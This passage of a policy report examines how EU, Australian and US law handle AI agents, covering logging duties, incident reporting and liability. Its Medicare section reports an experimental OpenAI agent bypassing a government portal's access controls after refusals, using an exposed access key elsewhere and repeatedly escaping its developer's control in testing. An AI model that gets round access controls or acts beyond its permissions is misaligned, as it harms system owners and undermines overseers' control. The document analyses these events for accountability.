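| Recruitment agent receives the score | Provider | Not by name, but probably, to monitor the system |
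| Recruitment agent leaves her off the shortlist | Provider or retailer | Probably, to monitor the system |
| Recruiter approves the shortlist | Retailer | Not by name |

The Act therefore covers the message between the agents only indirectly. Because the score largely decided the outcome, a provider could hardly claim that it was irrelevant to monitoring. But the provider could argue that it only had to log the score, not the exact request or the version of the screening agent that answered it.

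It may also be impossible to match the two companies' logs. Suppose the provider's log shows that Leila's score arrived at 10.02, and the screening company's log shows 30 unnamed requests in that minute, four of which scored 41. An investigator could not tell from the logs which request was hers. A shared reference number would solve this, as it does for US brokers, but the Act does not require one.

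The provider can fill the gap by contract. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system. The Omnibus added models to this list. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It could require the screening company to log the provider's reference number, keep its records for two years and produce them within two days of a request. These terms would cost little, but the Act does not spell them out, so the companies would have to propose them.

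The provider's duties could shift to the retailer if the retailer had connected the screening agent itself. Article 25 treats a company as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Adding an outside agent that scores every applicant may well count as a substantial modification if the original provider had not planned for it. The original provider would then have to help the retailer comply. The Omnibus now specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

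### Services that an agent finds for itself

A written agreement is hardly possible if the agent chooses a service while it is running. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a system that combines several models and calls outside web services, and that might be used to analyse job applications. The provider may not know who all its suppliers are, and a web service may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Free web services do not usually have open-source licences, so the exemption for open-source tools does not usually cover them.

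Read literally, Article 25 requires the provider to make a separate agreement with every supplier, including its suppliers' own suppliers. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which each company deals only with its direct suppliers, and those suppliers collect what is needed from their own. A provider with three suppliers, each of which has four more, needs 15 agreements under the literal reading but only three in a chain. The chain is more practical because it follows existing business relationships, but Article 25 barely covers duties between a supplier and its own suppliers, so Schnurr wants official guidance on those duties.

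Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, a search engine might acquire duties under the Act because an AI recruitment agent had used it. This worry is reasonable, but his rule would exclude the services that an investigator would find hardest to trace. If the recruitment agent picked a screening service from an online directory, that service would owe the provider no information. CERRE, the research centre that published the paper, received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large suppliers might benefit from a narrow duty, though the views are Schnurr's own.

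The provider's own duties may offer a better answer. The provider has to make the whole system comply, whatever obligations its suppliers have to it. If it can't get adequate records from a service, it could prevent the agent from using that service for high-risk decisions. Limiting the agent to an approved list of services would make it less flexible, but this seems a reasonable tradeoff for hiring decisions.

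### Standards and guidance

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC began work on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international bodies ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. Both were still drafts in 2025.

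The EU delayed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request new standards that would help manufacturers comply with the Act and product safety law together (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the new starting dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to show compliance some other way. A logging standard could close the gap in Leila's case by requiring a shared identifier for every call to another company's system.

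The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published its draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft explains when linked agents are high-risk but not what they must log. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 and plans others on the requirements for high-risk systems. Its AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms for providers and their suppliers.

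### Whether the rules suit agents

Critics think the rules fit a single system with a fixed purpose and a supervisor who can keep up with it. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a three-day workshop of 30 experts. They argue that legal duties attach to roles such as provider and deployer, which are hard to apply when work passes through several companies' software. A supervisor may see only the final result when the mistake happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated task. Another company may control the log, and the agent may act faster than anyone can review its work.

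These are expert judgements about a law that no authority has yet enforced against a high-risk agent. The Act's wording also supports its defenders, because duties that describe results and not a particular technology can apply to agents without amendment. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy. Providers must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from such interaction, and oversight must suit the system's level of autonomy. Jenkins and colleagues partly agree with the defenders, because they think the main task is to make existing duties work across supply chains.

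#### When the purpose changes

The Act's reliance on an intended purpose is harder to defend. Suppose the manager of a small firm asks a general office agent to read 300 job applications and name the best five. If the agent's provider had not clearly excluded recruitment, the agent would be high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft. If the provider had consistently excluded it, the firm has probably changed the agent's purpose. Schnurr thinks a deployer in this position would likely become the provider of a high-risk system.

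The manager's one-sentence instruction would then require the small firm to have a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original provider would have no duty to cooperate if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Act therefore assigns responsibility to a company that almost certainly can't carry it out. In practice this amounts to a ban on using the agent for hiring, which may be sensible, but only if the manager knows about it. A provider could help by making the agent refuse such requests.

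#### When the reviewer cannot keep up

Leila's case shows why speed is a problem even when a person makes the final decision. If reading an application properly takes two minutes, reading all 5,000 would take one recruiter about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. She reads only the 60 on the shortlist, which takes two hours. She may notice that a shortlisted candidate is unsuitable, but she never sees the other 4,940 applications, so she can't catch a good candidate whom the agent rejected.

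Article 14 does not require her to read them all, and defenders would say it allows better methods. She could read a random sample of 100 rejected applications in three hours and 20 minutes. If the agent had wrongly rejected 5 per cent of them, the sample would contain five mistakes on average, with a less than 1 per cent chance of containing none. If she recognised the mistakes, she would learn that the agent had a serious fault, and the retailer could stop it and screen the applications again. Sampling works here because she can see a wrongful rejection by reading that application alone.

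Article 14 is flexible enough to allow this method, but it also allows a much weaker one. A provider could recommend that the recruiter review only the shortlist and call this proportionate, and Article 14 does not specifically rule that out. A standard or guideline could require deployers to check a sample of the applicants an agent rejects.

#### When the log is itself a risk

A complete log of the recruitment agent would contain thousands of CVs, some with details of people's health or families. To limit surveillance, Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered logs with role-based access and different retention periods for routine data and for evidence a regulator may need.

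In Leila's case, the companies could keep the score, the job criteria, the agents' versions and a hash of her CV for several years, but delete the CV itself much sooner, as aiAuthZ does with sensitive entries. If she complained later and still had the original file, an investigator could check it against the hash and then assess whether 41 was a reasonable score.

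## The Australian Medicare portal breach and the duty to report incidents

Logs are of little use if nobody knows there is an incident to investigate. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got past the access controls of a website run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved files that were not public. Services Australia found out 84 days later from an email that OpenAI sent, apparently without any legal duty to do so.

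The website publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, mainly for researchers. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and expected it to use published figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

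### How the 84 days passed

Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. The date of discovery comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

| 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
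| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 93 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach | 98 |

Almost two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It began reviewing its earlier training and test runs only after the Hugging Face attack in July, and it had billions of them to search.

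OpenAI then waited another 30 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They had also been trying to work out a standard for voluntary notices, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. During this time, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the government received formal notice only about a week later, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

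The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where members of the public report security weaknesses, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email was sent. A legal deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened this part of the delay, which depended on who watched the inbox and whom they had to tell.

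### What Services Australia could see

The portal refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the blocks were "clearly coming back [and] telling the AI agent, 'no'". But the agency seems not to have noticed the refusals or the entry. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The government has not published the findings of its review, so outsiders do not know what the portal's logs recorded.

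Even a complete log would probably not have identified OpenAI. A web server typically records the time of each request, the page requested and the visitor's network address. The agent had not used a private account, so there was no username to record. If a program runs in a data centre, its network address often leads only to a cloud company. That company may know who its customer is, but would normally need a good reason to reveal the name. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so it could not have given the company a reason.

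OpenAI's models also visited three other Australian government sites in June, and the logs there could have been even more misleading. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents used other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's logs may show those companies' addresses. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key, and a log would normally attribute such requests to the key's owner. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool supplied the credentials for visitors' requests, so the model's requests may have looked like anyone else's. A signed agent identity would have helped trace the requests only if the agents had presented it.

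Hugging Face detected the July attack itself but could not tell who was behind it. Services Australia depended on OpenAI to learn both that a breach had happened and who was behind it. On 24 September, Marles said the visits to the other three sites appeared to be entirely normal. Four days later, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to government websites in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its account included the exposed key in Victoria and failed attempts to bypass controls at the institute.

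### The hearing and the government's response

At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI would in future notify affected organisations even when it did not fully understand what had happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The quick alert is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the account comes from OpenAI itself.

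Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

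On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider mandatory reporting of incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", within a set time. Another is that it explore legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not yet said how soon companies would have to report incidents.

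### Existing reporting duties

Several laws already require companies to report AI incidents or data breaches, though none was written for a case quite like this one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover developers of the most capable AI models. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for those models. The main duties are:

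| Law | Trigger | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The provider or deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority in the country where it happened |
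| EU AI Act, most capable models | A serious incident | Under the code, when the provider learns its model was involved | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer discovers it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
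| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | The developer learns of it or has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Australia, Privacy Act | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | The organisation holding the information suspects a breach | Up to 30 days to assess it, then notice as soon as practicable | The privacy regulator and affected people |
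| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data becomes aware | 72 hours where feasible | The data protection authority, and affected people if the risk is high |

#### The same rules applied to the Medicare breach

The EU's 15-day reporting rule for high-risk AI systems did not apply to the breach. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, the breach happened outside the EU, and researching medical spending is not a high-risk use. Reading aggregate statistics and internal files would probably not count as a serious incident either. If the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 26 August, 15 days before it wrote to Services Australia.

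The EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have given OpenAI until 16 August. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The model was experimental and OpenAI did not intend to release it, so it probably fell outside the rule. It is also debatable whether the breach counted as serious.

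SB 53 was in force and its duties can extend to models that a developer uses only internally. Its deadline would also have been 26 August, but its trigger is very narrow. A critical safety incident involves one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
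- a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nothing in the public accounts of the Medicare breach meets this definition. The RAISE Act's definition is very similar, so the Act would probably not have applied even if it had been in force. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 14 August.

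The data-breach laws would not have applied either, because nobody has found that the agent took personal information. Even if it had, the Australian duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the information. The agency could hardly have suspected a breach before its staff read OpenAI's email on 11 September, so it would have had until about 11 October to finish its assessment. The law would not have required OpenAI to alert the agency.

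None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. The AI laws require reports to public authorities, which might pass on a warning but may be in a different country from the victim. The closest duty is in the GDPR, which requires a company that processes personal data for another organisation to tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay, but OpenAI was not working for Services Australia.

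This gap is serious because the owner is the one who can fix the weakness and replace any stolen credentials. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell the owner within 72 hours of discovery would have moved the warning from 10 September to 14 August.

### Whether the clock rewards weak monitoring

Even with a 72-hour deadline, Services Australia would have heard about the breach 57 days after it happened, because the deadline starts at discovery and does not make discovery any faster.

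Suppose two developers' agents break into similar websites on 1 March, and the law gives each developer 15 days from discovery to report the breach. The first developer checks its logs every day, finds the breach on 2 March and must report it by 17 March. The second rarely checks, finds its breach on 1 May and has until 16 May. The first would break the law by reporting on 18 March, even though the second could lawfully report almost two months later. A developer that never checked its logs, and so never discovered the breach, would not have to report it.

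Starting the clock at the breach itself would remove this advantage, but it would give developers a good reason not to search old records. Any breach they found after the deadline had passed would already put them in violation. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a search. With a 15-day limit from the date of the breach, the report would have been due on 3 July, more than a month before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

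US health privacy law offers a compromise by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a regulator decided that reasonable monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach within a week, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 10 July. It would be hard to decide what was reasonable for a developer with billions of runs. OpenAI's real-time monitoring suggests that much faster detection is possible, but OpenAI introduced it after the breach.

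A separate duty to monitor agents would be simpler to enforce. The law could require developers to monitor every agent that can reach the internet and punish them if they do not, while still giving them a fixed time from discovery to report what they find. Developers could then search old records without automatically being punished for each breach they found.

### The case against broad reporting duties

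A duty broad enough to cover the Medicare breach might produce far too many reports. If a developer ran two billion tests and one in a million contained something that could be called misaligned behaviour, it would have 2,000 incidents to report, and the regulator might miss the serious ones. In *a harder target*, geomastery adds that Australia's Department of Home Affairs conceded in a review that compliance reporting takes scarce cybersecurity staff away from responding to incidents.

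The law could reduce the number of reports by requiring an individual report only when an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, and a periodic summary of lesser incidents. By the October hearing OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, which is a lot of breaches but a manageable number of reports. Notifying a system's owner also takes much less work than writing a full investigation report for a regulator.

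Companies may also fear that a prompt report will become evidence against them. Their lawyers would then want to check every word, which would delay the warning. The Australian review proposes extending the idea behind the country's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how government may use information that companies share about cyber incidents. This would help as long as the protection covers only the report. A company that reports a test on time should still face any penalty for conducting it carelessly.

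Security risks are a reason to limit who sees the details of an incident report, but the owner of the affected system needs them to fix the problem. A report may describe a weakness that others could still exploit, so a regulator that collects many reports would be an attractive target, and an early public announcement could help attackers. As attacks get faster, it becomes more important to tell the owner quickly. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between the detection of a weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. At that pace, OpenAI's 30-day wait left the portal's owner unaware for a long time.

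Short deadlines also force companies to report before they know all the facts. This is a real drawback, but waiting does not guarantee accuracy. After a month, OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public account on 28 September it said that the model had retrieved some. The EU AI Act deals with early uncertainty by letting providers of high-risk systems send an incomplete first report and follow it with a full one. In August, OpenAI could have warned Services Australia and advised it to replace the portal's credentials as a precaution, before knowing whether the agent had taken any.

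## Liability law: who answers in court for an agent's actions

A company that no reporting rule covers can still be sued over what its agents did. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including the visits to Australian government websites. No court has yet ruled on his allegations. Bonta was still promoting the suit in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Neither side appears to have filed anything further by then.

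### California's case against OpenAI

California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

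The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Attorney General Bonta told reporters that he held OpenAI responsible and rejected shifting the blame to the machines. Because the state is suing over the company's own decisions, it does not have to prove which agent found the credentials or ran the first command.

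Matthias's lift manufacturer could say that nobody had predicted what the lift would do. The state points to the warnings OpenAI received in May and June to argue that OpenAI cannot say the same. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* reports a further allegation, that OpenAI monitored in real time the written reasoning of the models its employees used, but not that of agents in training. If this is true, OpenAI already had a way to monitor those agents.

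According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Clubic puts the number of incidents made public at 27. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI's figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some incidents may have been minor, but the state says it cannot tell because OpenAI answered its subpoenas of 30 September with a 14-page letter and no supporting documents, then sent redacted correspondence and material that was already public.

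California wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property acquired through it, and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. Penalties for misleading statements could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person misled. Hugging Face, whose security team spent two weeks on the attack, would probably have to bring its own case to recover the cost of that work.

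Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the reply of OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He says the company has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have. But pointing to other labs is a poor defence, because a danger that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

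The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court used public nuisance law to hold paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend public nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, and worried that doing so would let courts regulate almost any product. OpenAI could make a similar argument about AI testing. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional, and the court could decide it by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did.

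### Assigning an agent's act to a person

Software has no legal personality, so when an agent makes a promise or a decision, a court has to decide whose act it was. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page stating that the discount was not available after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

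In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. It did not need to determine how the chatbot had produced the answer. The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves open whether a company that supplies a faulty chatbot must reimburse the company that deploys it.

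One plaintiff wants to go further and hold OpenAI to a contract that ChatGPT attempted to sign, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. This claim looks harder to win than the one against Air Canada, which had deployed its chatbot to answer customers' questions. Few people would expect a general-purpose chatbot to have authority to make contracts for its developer.

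*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a software provider. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and says that all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley claimed, they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company acting for another, so it refers to Workday, not its software. Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a company that sells spreadsheet software and takes no part in the hiring decision.

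In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated. They also depend on the wording of US employment laws, so a court might treat a provider differently if its agent buys servers or deletes files. But a provider in Workday's position can no longer count on the employer being the only defendant.

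Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada came close to making this argument. The law creates no new right to sue, and it still lets the company present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The company may therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is often much the same as arguing that the agent acted on its own. AB 316 narrows the responsibility gap but leaves courts to decide what the people behind an agent should have expected. Because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff, it is also unclear whether it applies when a state sues on behalf of the public.

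In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for contracts between businesses. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute the actions of automated systems. If they have not, an action counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on the action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

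Under these rules, the company that ordered $16,000 of servers would probably have to pay for them, because its agent placed the order and the supplier had no reason to suspect that the limit was $10,000. If the agent had ordered 16,000 servers for an office of 20 people, the supplier would have had good reason to suspect a mistake. The model law does not specify whether the buyer can recover its loss from the agent's provider, or who pays if the deal harms an outsider.

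Courts can find it difficult to determine what a company knew when only its software took part in a deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market price. Most of the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the company's program. He had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake, so the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. An AI agent may negotiate a deal that no programmer considered, in which case a court would have to look instead at the instructions the deployer gave it or at what the deployer noticed later.

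### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Once a court knows whom to blame, the injured person still has to prove the case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes that proof easier for consumers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a person's own device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable if its defective product causes harm, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts consider two factors that matter for AI agents, the product's ability to keep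 learning after its sale and the effect of other products it can be expected to work with.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, a missing security update or a connected service under its control. But it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Some countries may remove this second defence. Where it remains, so does part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

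Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. A family whose agent deletes its photographs could claim for the cost of recovering them. But the directive would not help most of the people and companies harmed in earlier examples:

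| Who suffered the loss | Why the directive does not help |
|---|---|
| The company that overpaid for servers | It is a company, and its loss is purely financial |
| Daniel, whose agent books the wrong flight | His loss is purely financial |
| Leila, whom a screening agent rejects | A lost job opportunity is not a listed type of damage |
| Hugging Face | It is a company |

They would have to use contract law, national rules on negligence or, in Leila's case, discrimination law. The directive also puts liability mainly on manufacturers, importers and other suppliers. A deployer that only uses an agent is not liable under it.

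### One burst pipe, with and without logs

Suppose Marta buys a home agent in 2027. It controls her heating through a thermostat from another company and reads the outdoor temperature from a weather service that the agent's provider chose and built in. While she is away in January, the temperature falls to −10 °C (14 °F). The weather service has just switched its feed to Fahrenheit and sends the number 14 without a unit. The agent reads this as a mild 14 °C and turns the heating off for the week. The pipes freeze and burst, causing €20,000 of damage to her home and furniture.

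Marta has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If she can show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with a plumber's report and a phone app that shows the heating was off, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. What happens next depends on the logs:

| Step in the claim | All three companies kept full logs | No company kept logs for that week |
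|---|---|---|
| Proving the defect | The agent's log shows that it misread 14 | Marta needs the court to presume a defect |
| Proving the cause | The thermostat's log shows the agent's "off" command | Marta needs the court to presume this too |
| Answering the claim | The provider has little left to dispute | If the court presumes both, the provider must disprove one |
| Sharing the cost afterwards | The weather service's log shows the change of unit | The provider cannot show what the weather service did |

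With full logs, Marta can meet her burden of proof. The provider has to pay the whole €20,000 even though the weather service contributed, because each liable company owes the injured person the full amount. The weather service is probably liable as well, since the directive treats a digital service that a product needs to work as one of its components. The two companies can then dispute how much of the €20,000 each should bear.

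If there are no logs, two presumptions might help Marta. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, but Marta can't show which product malfunctioned. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. Suppose an expert thinks the agent, the weather data and the thermostat are equally likely to be at fault, and the court takes "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent. The chance that the thermostat was at fault is one in three, which is too low for a presumption. But the agent's provider is also responsible for the weather data it built in, so the chance that its product was defective is two in three. The court would presume in Marta's favour, and the provider would have to prove, without a log, that the thermostat was at fault.

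If Marta had subscribed to the weather service and connected it herself, the provider would not be responsible for its data. Each company would then have a one-in-three chance of being at fault, and she could lose her case against every one of them even though one of them certainly caused the damage.

The directive treats a company that hides a log more harshly than one that never kept it. If the company had the log and ignored the court's order to disclose it, the court would have to presume that the agent was defective. It would also have to presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage was typical of that defect. A company that never kept a log doesn't have that evidence at its disposal, so this rule doesn't apply, although national law may punish a company that deletes a log on purpose.

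The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Both individuals and companies could have used it, and it could have covered Leila's rejection. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. But if Leila's score was wrong for some other reason, she can rely only on her national law.

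### Negligence, strict liability and control

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a frost check would cost €2 per home each year and prevent a one in 5,000 chance of €20,000 of damage. The expected damage is €20,000 ÷ 5,000, or €4, so a provider that left out the check would be negligent. If an extra temperature sensor cost €10 and prevented only €3 more of expected damage, the provider could reasonably leave it out.

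Under a negligence rule, Marta would bear any loss that only the extra sensor could have prevented. Under strict liability, the provider would pay for that loss even if it hadn't been careless. The provider still wouldn't fit the sensor, because paying for the occasional flood is cheaper, but the price of the agent would include the cost of the damage it does. The choice of rule also affects how many agents companies use. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that remain, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to run ten agents or ten thousand.

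Some legal scholars, including Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, would adapt existing tort and agency law to AI agents. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, argued in 2024 that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies that use them to those standards. Courts can apply such standards without new legislation, as Moffatt's case shows. They can also require more care from a bank that runs a thousand agents than from a student who runs one.

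Negligence law works badly when the defendant holds the evidence. A claimant who has to show that a company was careless needs to know what its agent did, so the company may be better off keeping fewer records. Suppose a provider faces 100 claims like Marta's, each for €20,000. If 90 claimants would win with full logs and only 60 without them, the provider saves €600,000 by keeping no logs.

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a remedy. If a company failed to keep a log it should have kept, the court would presume whatever the log would have helped to prove, unless the company could show otherwise. In the example, up to 100 claimants might then win, so keeping no logs would cost the provider as much as €200,000 more than keeping them. This would remove most of the incentive to keep poor records. The remedy depends on a rule about what the company should have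 logged, and the EU AI Act provides one only for high-risk systems, in very general terms.

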